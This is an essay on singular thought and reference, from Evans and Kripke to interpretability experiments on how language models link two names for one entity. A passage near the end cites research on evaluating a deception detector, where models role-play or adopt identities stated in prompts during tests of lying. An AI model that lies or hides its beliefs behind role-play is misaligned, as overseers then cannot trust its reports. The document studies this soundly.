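Evans agreed that many thoughts need a causal link to their object, but he denied that the link is enough. He called the opposing view the photograph model, since a photograph is of a particular person solely because of how it was made. In his view, a thinker must also be able to distinguish the object from all other things, a requirement he called Russell's Principle. A thinker can do this by perceiving and locating the object, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing something true of it alone.

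Suppose a robot photographs two identical boxes in different corridors, and a fault then deletes one photograph and every record of times and places. On the photograph model, the remaining photograph is about the box it came from. On Evans's view, the robot has no thought about either box in particular, because it could not work out which box the photograph shows from anything it stores or can do.

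Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, argues that Burge's criticisms of Evans in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) rest on misreadings. Burge says people can think about someone through a name without knowing anything that singles that person out. Grush replies that Evans distinguished what a speaker's words refer to from what the speaker can think about. Someone who silently repeats a sentence in a language she doesn't understand isn't thereby thinking about the people it names.

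The second criticism concerns pictures. Evans gave the content of a photograph of a red ball on a yellow square as, roughly, "x is a red ball, y is a yellow square, and x is on y", which mentions no particular ball. Yet he also said that the photograph is of a particular ball, the one we have to compare it with to judge how accurately the camera worked. Burge takes Evans to mean that we judge the photograph's content against that ball, and finds this incoherent because a content that represents no particular ball can't be accurate or inaccurate about one.

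According to Grush, Burge misreads the definition, which concerns the accuracy of the mechanism that produced the picture, not the accuracy of the picture's content. A witness to a crime might write "X handed the loot to Y". This fits any such event, but to decide whether she is a good witness, we have to compare her statement with the event she saw. An engineer who tests a robot's camera likewise compares its output with the box in front of it, even if that output would fit thousands of boxes.

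Burge's third complaint is that Evans explained perceptual belief in terms of how we interpret speech, although animals and small children have perceptual beliefs without language. Grush answers that Evans was explaining why other people are inclined to attribute to someone a thought about whatever caused it. When a visitor to an office says that he would like to register a complaint, the receptionist may reply, "Then you want to see Mr X," even if the visitor has never heard of Mr X, because she knows his goal and what would satisfy it. Grush adds an example without speech. Scouts from a bee colony choose a hollow log, and experimenters replace it with a similar one before the colony arrives. Observers would naturally say that the colony wanted to move to the original log. An evaluator who traces a robot's record to its source may similarly be inclined to say that the record is about that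 source, because she knows that the robot's designers meant the record to describe whatever the robot photographed.

These replies show that Evans didn't make some of the mistakes attributed to him, but they don't show that Russell's Principle is true, and Grush doesn't claim that they do. Someone with a vague childhood memory of a clown at a party seems able to wonder what became of him, even if she could never pick him out. Evans can explain why we are tempted to say this, but it could still be true.

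The principle is less strict than it may sound. The philosopher John Campbell describes someone who sees a tomato in an angled mirror and thinks it is in a place where there is another, identical tomato. Grush argues that Evans can allow that the person is thinking about the tomato they see, provided they can find out where it is. So a robot that sees a box in the lobby mirror and puts it in the wrong place on its map could still pass if it could correct the error by driving round the corner. A fixed camera with no way to correct the error might fail, although it receives the same image.

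Openshaw (2018), in *Singular Representation*, connects singular thought with knowledge differently. On his account, a thinker's representation "locks on" to an object through a link that lets the thinker reliably form a relevant range of true beliefs about it. The surviving photograph would let the robot learn the box's colour and whether it was dented, but not where it is. Whether the robot's representation locks on to the box would therefore depend on which beliefs are relevant.

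### What a true report shows

In *The Reference Book* (2012), John Hawthorne and David Manley reject every substantive acquaintance requirement, a view they call liberalism. Much of their evidence comes from reports that seem true even though the believer has no special link to the object. To connect such reports with thoughts, the argument needs a principle that Goodman calls the tracking assumption in *Do Acquaintance Theorists Have an Attitude Problem?* It holds that "S believes that P" is true if and only if S has a belief whose content, as a theory of mind would specify it, is P. On this assumption, if a speaker truly reports that someone believes something of a particular object, the believer must have a singular thought about it.

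Goodman uses two cases to show how this assumption affects an acquaintance requirement. In the first, Gilbert comes home to find that someone has robbed him, sees footprints and works out that the burglar used the fire escape. A friend who knows that Gabby did it can truly tell her, "Gilbert knows that you broke in through the fire escape." An acquaintance theorist can accept this by counting footprints as contact. In the second case, Gerard wants to leave his money to a stranger, and his friends will toss a coin to choose between the first boy and the first girl born the next day at a certain hospital. Gerard has convinced himself that the coin will land heads, which would select the boy. The next day, before the toss, the friends discover that the boy's mother is French, and one of them remarks that Gerard believes the French woman's baby will inherit the money. This seems true, but Gerard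 has no causal link to the baby and no name for him. If he has a singular thought, it seems that anyone with a suitable description can have one.

Liberals will welcome that conclusion, but Goodman thinks it leaves liberalism unstable, because liberals still distinguish singular from descriptive content. Philosophers assign contents to thoughts to mark differences in how thinkers represent things. If Gerard's relation to the baby is the same whichever kind of content we assign, the distinction marks no such difference. Someone could give up the distinction, but Goodman prefers to give up the tracking assumption.

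She also has an argument that doesn't depend on defending singular thought. Suppose Jack recommends a mechanic he trusts, and the mechanic cheats Jack's friend. The friend can say, "Jack thinks the lying SOB who fixed my car is honest." Before discovering the fraud, the friend could have reported the same belief by saying that Jack thinks the mechanic with the shop at 57th and Ellis is honest. The friend's change of opinion can't have affected whether Jack's thought is singular, so the insult is poor evidence about that thought. But the example doesn't show that the thought is descriptive, since Jack has presumably met the mechanic. Gerard's case is stronger evidence against the tracking assumption.

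Reports of speech are loose in the same way. If François says that chartreuse is Maria's favourite colour, someone can point to a chartreuse dress and truly report him as saying that the colour of that dress is her favourite. Nobody concludes from this that "chartreuse" means "the colour of that dress". Goodman proposes that "believes" likewise expresses stricter or looser relations in different contexts. In ordinary conversation, a speaker often only needs to direct listeners to the right object.

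This weakens one of the arguments against a causal requirement. McKinsey borrows a story from Simon Blackburn about a man who treasures a handkerchief with traces of his mistress on it. His wife secretly replaces it with a clean one and later gloats, "He expected it to have lipstick marks on it!" The new handkerchief had no part in causing his expectation, so McKinsey concludes that thoughts can be about objects that didn't cause them. Without the tracking assumption, we can accept what the wife says and still hold that her husband's expectation was about the old handkerchief.

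Openshaw develops this kind of response for acquaintance theorists. In his example, the Queen asks her assistant, M, to choose which of six top-performing spies, one on each continent, will receive a medal for heroism. M rolls a die, which selects the spy in Asia, and looks up his name, Bond. She tells the Queen only that she has chosen someone. At the ceremony, M can truly say that the Queen believes that Bond is a hero. Openshaw identifies three principles that conflict over this report:

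- Harmony: a true de re report requires the subject to believe a singular content.
- Sufficiency: believing a singular content is enough for having a singular thought.
- Constraint: a singular thought requires acquaintance.

He keeps Harmony and Constraint and restricts Sufficiency. At the ceremony, "believes" expresses an undemanding relation, so the Queen can believe a singular content without having a singular thought. Among philosophers discussing how minds represent things, the word expresses a stricter relation, and M's sentence could be false. This solution creates a problem for acquaintance theorists, who have often used the way people talk about belief as evidence for their requirement. They have to show that the speakers were using the strict sense.

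Schwarz is more sceptical in *Epistemic Counterparts 2*. On his analysis, "S believes that x is F" is true if x plays some suitable role and S believes that whatever plays that role is F. He argues that neither acquaintance nor a mental file determines which roles are suitable. In a case from Bas van Fraassen, a student tells her mother about a conversation with the college registrar, and the mother exclaims, "He must think I am rich!" She may well be right, although the registrar has had no contact with her and probably has no file on her. Conversely, if Ralph once talked in a café to the shortest spy without suspecting him, he has had contact with the man and may have a file on him, but that doesn't make it true that Ralph believes that this man is a spy.

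An acquaintance theorist might reply that Ralph's belief that someone is a spy has to be about the person he met. But Schwarz gives a case that satisfies this condition. Mary Harshbarger saw a dark figure coming through the woods and took it for a bear, but it was her husband, Mark. We can say that Mary believed that Mark was a bear if we are discussing that moment, but not if we are discussing how their marriage had changed over the years. Schwarz thinks the context determines which role matters, the figure in the woods or the husband she knew. He concludes that de re reports probably don't capture an important kind of mental state.

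His cases are good evidence against the tracking assumption but weaker evidence for that conclusion. An acquaintance theorist can say that Mary had a singular thought about the figure in the woods, and that this is still true of her when the conversation turns to her marriage.

A robot causes an accident because its camera software mistakes a kneeling technician, Deniz, for a box. In an accident report, an investigator can say that the robot took Deniz for a box. In a review of the robot's staff records, which correctly list Deniz as a technician, it would be wrong to say that the robot thinks Deniz is a box, even though the state that caused the accident is the same in both discussions.

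An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and credit a system with a singular representation it lacks. If Mrs Okafor hears that the docked robot treats every Tuesday parcel as containing glass, she might say, "So it thinks my vase is fragile." An evaluator who accepts the tracking assumption would have to conclude that the robot has a singular representation of the vase. Rejecting the assumption lets the evaluator agree with Mrs Okafor and still report that the robot has only a general rule.

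### Dennett's challenge

Daniel Dennett, in "Beyond Belief" (1982), denied that de re belief is a distinct kind of psychological state. He proposed to describe a subject by its notional world, roughly the environment to which its present beliefs and dispositions would be best suited. Which real things, if any, correspond to the objects in that world is a separate question. On this approach, Ralph's suspicion of the man in the brown hat can differ from his belief about the shortest spy in how much detail it contains and what he can do with it, so we don't need two kinds of belief to explain why only the first would interest the police.

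On this view, each delivery robot has a fragile parcel at door 3 in its notional world. The robot that photographed the box has a more detailed one, with a dent and a label number. An evaluator could compare the detail and usefulness of the two records without classifying them as de re or de dicto.

One reply imagines two robots in duplicate buildings. With identical photographs, they have the same notional world, but their records are about different boxes. Dennett can accept this because he is asking about kinds of psychological state, and the difference lies in the robots' surroundings. The strongest reply therefore appeals to a difference inside the system. Sawyer's distinction implies that a thought with a place for an object differs in structure from a thought that only states a condition, even if no object fills that place.

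An engineer could look for this difference by telling each robot that its stored descriptions are wrong. Suppose she tells the robot that photographed the box that the box isn't at door 3, isn't dented and doesn't have the label number the robot recorded. If its record has a place for an object, the robot can correct each field and keep the record. If she tells the docked robot that there is no parcel at door 3, its entry has no remaining subject, and the robot should delete it. Even if the docked robot had twenty more rules about Tuesday parcels, its entry would still depend on there being a parcel at door 3.

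Dennett could say that the corrected record still contains a hidden description, such as "whatever caused this record". An engineer can describe the box that way, but the robot could make all the corrections without storing or using that description. The reply therefore seems to show that there are two kinds of internal structure, which an evaluator should report separately from the amount of detail. It doesn't show that the first robot's record is about any real box, because a record that came from a reflection could be corrected in the same way.

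## Testing how a language model represents one object under two names

An engineer can open the delivery robot's entry for a box, correct its fields and see whether the record survives, but a language model has no labelled entries. It computes its answers from numbers called weights, which training adjusts, and activations, which the model recalculates for each text. To find out whether the model has anything like an object record, an investigator must draw inferences from its answers or search those numbers.

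Suppose a model has learned from an apartment building's message archive that Mrs Okafor is both the tenant of flat 12 and the treasurer of the residents' association. The archive mentions a parcel only in connection with flat 12, and the courier knows Mrs Okafor only as the tenant. An investigator could ask the model whether the treasurer is expecting a parcel, which requires the model to combine the two descriptions. The investigator could also ask how the courier would answer the same question, which requires the model to keep them separate. A model that always combined them would get the courier's answer wrong, so the investigator needs a separate test for each ability.

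### Reports about what other people believe

AI researchers worked on cases like the courier's long before large language models existed. Rapaport (1986), in *Logical Foundations for Belief Representation*, designed a system that reasons about the beliefs of its users and other agents. One of his examples is a person who believes that the Evening Star is a planet and that the Morning Star isn't, without realising that they are the same. The system represents this person's beliefs using separate items for the Evening Star and the Morning Star, so it doesn't have to treat him as contradicting himself.

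In another example, a journal has secretly appointed John as its editor. John believes that the editor is rich and that he himself is not. The system stores the fact that John is the editor, but it must not infer that John believes himself to be rich. Rapaport could block this inference because he wrote the system's inference rules and users had to state beliefs in a fixed, unambiguous form. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, which has to learn from ordinary text how reports of belief work.

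Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether two early models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, had learned this. They generated pairs of sentences that differ only in using a name or a description for the same thing:

- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos." The verb creates no opaque context, so the sentences are equivalent.
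- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space." These count as non-equivalent, because she might be a neighbour of Gagarin's who doesn't know that he has been to space.

They used only names and descriptions that the model could already connect, which they checked by having it complete sentences such as "The official language of Laos is known as". This left 1,606 facts for GPT-2-XL and 2,962 for BERT-large. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to predict whether the sentences in a pair were equivalent.

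The probe was right every time on simple sentences, but it only had to detect a verb such as "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined a clause containing such a verb to one without, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin." Every pair now had both kinds of verb, so the right label depended on which clause contained the swapped name. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Probe accuracy | GPT-2-XL | BERT-large |
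|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Joined clauses, equivalent pairs | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| Joined clauses, non-equivalent pairs | 15.5% | 29.6% |
| Joined clauses, overall | 50.4% | 51.0% |

They also compared the activations for the two sentences directly, without a probe. If the models represented opacity, equivalent sentences should have had more similar activations than non-equivalent ones, but there was no significant difference in either model. Training the models themselves further on up to 10,000 labelled pairs didn't help. But with enough pairs, accuracy approached 100%, though the models may have found a subtler shortcut.

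One explanation is that opacity makes the meaning of an expression depend on its context. To study this separately, Wu and colleagues trained models on an artificial language of logical formulas. When every expression had a fixed meaning, a probe on a model built like GPT-2 predicted whether two formulas were equivalent with 98.8% accuracy. When some symbols reversed their meaning in certain contexts, accuracy fell to 79.9%, so context dependence made the language harder, but not impossible, to learn.

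The labels in the English experiment are questionable, however. "She wants to meet the first person in space" also has a de re reading, which is true of Gagarin's neighbour if she wants to meet him, even if she doesn't know he went to space. On that reading, the two sentences are equivalent. Wu and colleagues say that people without training would probably judge such pairs equivalent, and the probes also tended to classify them that way. The experiment is good evidence that the probes couldn't recover the de dicto labels from these two models, but weaker evidence that the models had misinterpreted English. A fairer test would include a story about what the woman knows, so that only one answer is correct.

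*Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) reports informal tests of later models, of which GPT-4 and Llama 3 did best. All the models allowed "Madrid" to replace "the capital of Spain" in a sentence about Maria's beliefs, which produced "Maria thinks that Madrid was not always Madrid". This is plainly a mistake, but it isn't specific to belief. The same swap would also be wrong in "Madrid was not always the capital of Spain", where the description gives a status that Madrid once lacked rather than picking out a city. In another mistake, closer to the courier's case, the models concluded that Devon knows that Olga is a student. This followed only if Devon knew that she was a client, and nothing indicated that he did.

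Most recent work uses false-belief stories. In the best-known one, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is away. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave such stories to two models with about seven billion weights each. Their probes could separately decode what the main character believed and what was true. The survey adds that the best models match people on many such tests, but that small changes in format can still disrupt their performance.

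These stories don't test opacity. Maxi is wrong about the chocolate's location, not its identity, so any term for the chocolate would work equally well in a report of his belief. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of such tests, has a separate category for false beliefs about identity, in which one thing looks, sounds or smells like another. A test for the courier's case should come from this category and use two terms for one person.

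The wording of the question also matters. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts such as "John thinks the wine is in the..." with "John goes to get the wine from the...". Models do better on false-belief stories when the prompt contains "thinks". But the word may push them towards any answer that differs from the wine's real location, in which case they would answer wrongly when John's belief is true. A test should therefore include stories in which the courier knows that the tenant is the treasurer.

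### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model itself connects two terms for one person by training models on facts about invented celebrities. One group of training texts gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group contained 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. A third group stated other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

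Each of these facts states an identity. If learning the one about Hawthorne created a single record that the model could reach through either term, the order of the terms in a question shouldn't matter. But GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the order. When questions kept the training order, it gave the right name in 96.7% of cases for facts learned with the description first, and the right description in 50.0% for facts learned with the name first. When questions reversed the order, its accuracy on the same two sets of facts was 0.1% and 0.0%. For facts learned with the name first, the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one.

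Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't identify Tom Cruise as her son. This result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its training to protect people's privacy may have suppressed some answers.

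The problem affects facts that a model learned in training. If the prompt contains "A is B", the model can easily infer "B is A". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that models understand inverse relations, and attributes the failure to the order in which they process words. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero. It also helps to check that a reversed question is fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, "Rex is a dog" doesn't tell anyone which dog is meant by "a dog".

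Changes to training can largely remove the failure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on texts both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. But this improvement doesn't show whether such a model now has one record or two. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied two other remedies, both of which hide some of the words in a text and train the model to restore them. On the invented celebrities, one raised accuracy on reversed questions to 86.4% and the other to 45.0%. Accuracy fell to zero when training never required the model to restore the name that came first.

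Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact and for its reverse, and found that the two remained far apart. They also trained a probe to recognise the difference between a fact's activations and those of its reverse. For one remedy, the probe couldn't distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. For the other, it mostly confused the reverse with another fact about the same entity, which suggests that the model organised its facts more by subject. They conclude that models trained either way probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, although the probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

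Newer models still have more trouble with reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks for the club and a reverse question asks for the band. To count as knowing a fact, a model had to answer both kinds. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when they could choose the answer from a list, so they had often stored the information but had trouble retrieving it. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning.

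So reversed questions can't prove whether a model has a shared record. A model that fails may have one but be unable to reach it from one side, and a model that succeeds may have learned the same fact twice. This also affects Wu's experiment, which checked each model only from description to name. GPT-2-XL could have passed the check for "Lao" without any connection from "Lao" to "the official language of Laos".

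### Changing a fact under one name

Another approach is to change what a model says about something under one name and see whether its answers under another name change too. Even without such a change, the choice of name affects the answers. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. The answers were most consistent between spelling variants and much less so between alternative names or abbreviations. Sometimes a model answered incorrectly when the question used the title of the subject's Wikipedia article but correctly when it used another name, so a single wrong answer shows little about what a model has stored.

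Knowledge editing alters a model so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) includes a test called subject aliasing, which checks whether an edit made under one name carries over to the subject's other names. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses this test and another for descriptions. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name that sibling when asked for a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. The edit should also leave unrelated facts about Prince unchanged.

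A model could pass the description test in two ways. The name and the description might lead to the same stored information, or the model might first work out that the founder is Prince and then look up Prince's sibling. Either would help someone asking about the founder, but only the first would be a shared record. An investigator has to look at the activations to tell them apart.

### Probes and patches

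If a probe trained on a model's activations can predict which person a text is about, the activations contain information about who the person is. But the investigator needs to check that the probe hasn't learned the task by itself. Wu and colleagues checked this for the artificial language by training the same kind of probe on a model with random weights, where it did no better than chance.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether five models produce similar activations for mentions of the same entity and different activations for mentions of different entities. Its scores, which resemble precision and recall, ranged from 0.66 to 0.9. Some of the similarity between mentions of the same entity could come from shared words, such as the surname in "Ngozi Okafor" and "Mrs Okafor". *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025)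 found that a single activation halfway through the model is enough to recover the whole name if the name is frequent in the training data. It is not enough for rarer names, but models can still copy them from their input.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it, as follows:

1. The investigator runs the model on "The tenant's parcel contains a vase. The parcel contains a..." and saves the activations.
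2. She runs it on the same text with "lamp" in place of "vase".
3. During this second run, she replaces one activation with the saved one from the first run.
4. If the model now answers "vase", the answer depends on information that this activation carries.

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) applies a related method to pronouns. It uses pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, and traces how information travels from that word to the place where the model selects between the two possible referents.

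Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) used interventions of this kind to study binding, the problem of keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. A model might read that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt found that the activations for "Alice" and "France" share a component, which they call a binding ID, and that those for "Bob" and "Thailand" share a different one. When they swapped the binding IDs, the models paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested.

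A binding ID is like a temporary label that connects Alice's name to whatever the text says about her, without itself describing her. This makes it the closest thing in a language model to the place for an object that distinguished the two robots' records. However, a binding ID belongs to one text, and it needn't correspond to anything in the weights that persists between conversations.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the labels largely encode the order in which a text mentions things, and that editing this information makes a model assign the wrong contents to a box. Its texts are artificial and use names that the model processes as single units, so longer descriptions might work differently. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) found similar order labels in stories about two characters who may not see each other's actions.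 The model uses these labels to connect each character with an object and with the state the character believes it is in. To adapt this to the courier's case, an investigator would write stories in which one woman appears under two descriptions, then check whether the model gives both descriptions the same label when it represents the facts but different labels when it represents the courier's beliefs.

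Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises an entity from its training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at any one time. Some features became active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it couldn't. Strengthening the features for unknown names made a chat model decline to answer questions about famous people, while strengthening those for known names made it invent facts about people it had no information on. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, in which features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline.

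These features affect what a model does, but they don't show which entity it has recognised, since the same feature can respond to a footballer and a film star. They also don't show whether two terms refer to the same entity. The name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" might activate the features for unknown names even in a model that has plenty of information about Tom Cruise's mother. An investigator could use the features to check that a model has some information under each of two descriptions before testing whether that information is connected.

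### One hundred people under two descriptions

The following experiment and its results are invented. An investigator makes up 100 people and gives each of them two descriptions that have no important words in common. One woman, for example, is both "the cellist who lives above Brandt's bakery" and "the owner of the red barge at Pier 6". The investigator trains a model on short texts that give five facts about each person under each description, but no text contains both descriptions of the same person. The model learns under both descriptions, for instance, that this woman is studying Finnish. The investigator confirms that the model answers correctly in all cases and saves a copy of the model.

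She then changes one fact under the first description, so that the model outputs that the cellist is studying Welsh. She asks which language the owner of the red barge is studying, without mentioning the cellist, and counts how often the answer changes to Welsh. She also asks about an unrelated person who was studying Finnish, to check whether the edit has made "Welsh" a more likely answer to any question about languages.

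Next, she returns to the saved copy and adds texts stating that the cellist and the barge owner are the same person. She makes the same change again and repeats the questions. Because merely mentioning two people together might connect them, she also trains a third version on texts stating that the cellist and the barge owner are cousins. Here is how many of the 100 answers changed:

| What the model learned about the two descriptions | Same person, other description | Unrelated person |
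|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 7 |
| That they describe cousins | 22 | 9 |
| That they describe the same person | 81 | 10 |

The difference between 9 and 7 before the disclosure is well within what chance would produce with 100 people. It is not a fault in the model, because nothing had yet linked the two descriptions. Ralph was in much the same position before anyone told him about Ortcutt. If the model had scored 81 at this stage, the investigator should have checked whether her training texts had leaked the connection.

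After the disclosure, the difference was 71 points. The texts about cousins produced a difference of 13, which must come from something other than identity, perhaps from the descriptions appearing together. The remaining 58 points seem to depend on the model having learned that the descriptions belong to one person.

The investigator should repeat the experiment in the other direction, by changing a fact about the barge owner and asking about the cellist. If every disclosure mentioned the cellist first, she might expect different results because of the reversal curse. If changes carried over in only one direction, the model would probably have learned a rule for getting from one description to the other. She should also ask about the four facts she didn't change, since an edit that scrambled everything about the barge owner could produce some of the same answers.

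Even if changes carry over both ways, the model could have one merged record or two linked records. Patching can help distinguish these. The investigator can save the activations at the end of "the cellist who lives above Brandt's bakery" and insert them at the end of the other description. If the model has a merged record, it should answer all five questions as before, including the one about the language. But if it reaches the new fact by first recalling that the barge owner is the cellist, blocking that step should bring back the answer "Finnish" and leave the other answers unchanged.

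Finally, one question can test both abilities together. A harbour inspector knew that the barge owner was studying Finnish, and nobody has told him that she is the cellist or that the cellist has switched to Welsh. If asked which language the barge owner is studying, he would say Finnish. A model that has merged the two descriptions should still be able to predict his answer, while giving "Welsh" as its own.

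### Word association and role-play

Answers can change together for reasons other than a shared record. If the descriptions were "the cellist above the bakery" and "the baker's musical tenant", answers about both could change simply because the words are related. The unrelated person's description should therefore resemble the cellist's as closely as the barge owner's does. The results for spelling variants also suggest that a test using "N. Okafor" and "Ngozi Okafor" would be too easy.

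Role-play is harder to rule out. If the investigator puts the disclosure in a prompt, such as "You are a harbour clerk who knows that the cellist owns the barge", the model may answer as the clerk without treating the cellist and the barge's owner as the same person outside that role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same difficulty in tests of whether models lie. In one such test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent and included stage directions. Such role-play almost always ended when a follow-up message told the model to stop role-playing and describe itself.

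When a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A prompt telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that a prompt can sometimes, but not always, change what a model believes. An investigator therefore can't assume either that a model believes an identity stated in a prompt or that it is only playing along. Putting the disclosure in the training texts and asking the questions in several unrelated formats would help.

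Role-play undermines some conclusions more than others. A reader of Stevenson's novel who learns that Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde are the same man can use what they know about one to answer questions about the other, without believing that either existed. A model that treats the cellist as a character in a story could likewise have one record for her. The investigator could then correctly say that the model uses one record for both descriptions, but not that it believes the cellist owns a barge.

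### A shared record without an object

If the model passes all these checks, the investigator can say that it treats the two descriptions as about one thing. It has something that collects information given under either description and makes it available under both. This resembles Kaplan's vividness, because it concerns how large a part the cellist plays in the model's answers and depends only on the model's present state.

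The experiment can show that a model treats two terms as coreferring, but the investigator has to check outside the model whether they do. Suppose the archive wrongly states that the tenant of flat 12 is the treasurer, when they are two different women. A model that learns from the archive will carry changes over from one description to the other as reliably as if the statement were true, and its record will mix facts about both women.

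The results also do not show that the record is about anyone who exists. The investigator made up all 100 people, and a model could still score 100 out of 100. If she had used real people, the same internal states could have produced the same score. To connect those states to real people, she would need evidence about where the names and descriptions in the training texts came from.

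## Whether training on text links a model to the objects it names

Suppose the 100 people in the experiment had been real, and everyone who wrote about them had known them. The model's information about the cellist would then have come from people who had heard her play. Whether its outputs would be about her depends on how words keep their reference as they pass from one user to the next. Kripke gave the best-known account of how names do this, and philosophers now disagree about whether names still keep their reference when the last user is a language model.

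### From Shakespeare to a model's output

In Kripke's account, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends. Other people meet him, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". Someone who has only heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the market place can refer to him, even without remembering who mentioned him or being able to tell him from another physicist. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* divides this account into two parts. In reference-fixing, someone introduces a name, either in the presence of the thing or by description, as Leverrier might have named Neptune. In reference-transmission, a hearer picks up the name and intends to use it for the same thing as the speaker. Kripke says he wouldn't meet this condition if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to use it for his pet aardvark.

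Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the example of a student, Luke, to show that the causal chain behind a name matters more than what a speaker knows. Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from reading one sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet if Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants traced the same words in the sand, the pattern wouldn't be about either man.

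For a language model, the chain from Shakespeare might run as follows:

1. People who know Shakespeare use his name for the man himself.
2. People who never met him pick up the name and intend to use it for the same man. Centuries later, one of them writes a biography.
3. A printer makes thousands of copies, and somebody scans one and puts the text online.
4. A developer adds the text to a model's training data. Software splits it into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes.
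5. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better, including the tokens that make up "Shakespeare".
6. A user asks who wrote *Hamlet*, and the model outputs "Shakespeare".

Kripke's account covers steps 1 and 2. At step 3, nobody needs to intend anything about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine that a page falls out of the biography and into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Step 4 is more copying. Most of the disagreement concerns step 5, because the name in the model's output, unlike the name on the photocopy, usually doesn't come from one particular printed name. Thousands of occurrences of "Shakespeare" have each changed the weights slightly, and so has a great deal of text about other people.

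### Whether training counts as a link

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people's conversations until it can imitate them perfectly. It uses the word "coconut" just as they do, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word to coconuts, so Bender and Koller held that it doesn't know what "coconut" means. Bender and other colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots", and some philosophers have concluded that the models' outputs are meaningless.

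Mandelkern and Linzen reply with externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker. Many English speakers can't tell a beech from an elm, but their word "beech" still refers to beeches, partly because they defer to people who can. On this view, the octopus might produce a word that refers to coconuts even if it couldn't recognise one. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen for sending and receiving text. If Izzy learned to converse, most of us would accept that he could refer to Peano.

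This is a good answer to the claim that text can't connect anyone to the world. It doesn't show that a model's words refer, because Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community that uses the name "Peano" for Peano. Izzy is also a person with intentions, so someone who thinks reference requires intentions can accept that his words refer and deny that a model's do.

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and argues that they can still use names to refer without the intention Kripke requires. He thinks the purpose of Kripke's condition is to ensure that a new user's use of a name continues other people's use of it. People can ensure this by intending, when they pick up a name, to use it as others do. Afterwards they only have to avoid forming a contrary intention, since people usually say "Obama" without thinking about whose usage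 they are following. Koch thinks a model's design can ensure the same continuity, because developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do. A developer could train a model to use names differently, but current developers don't.

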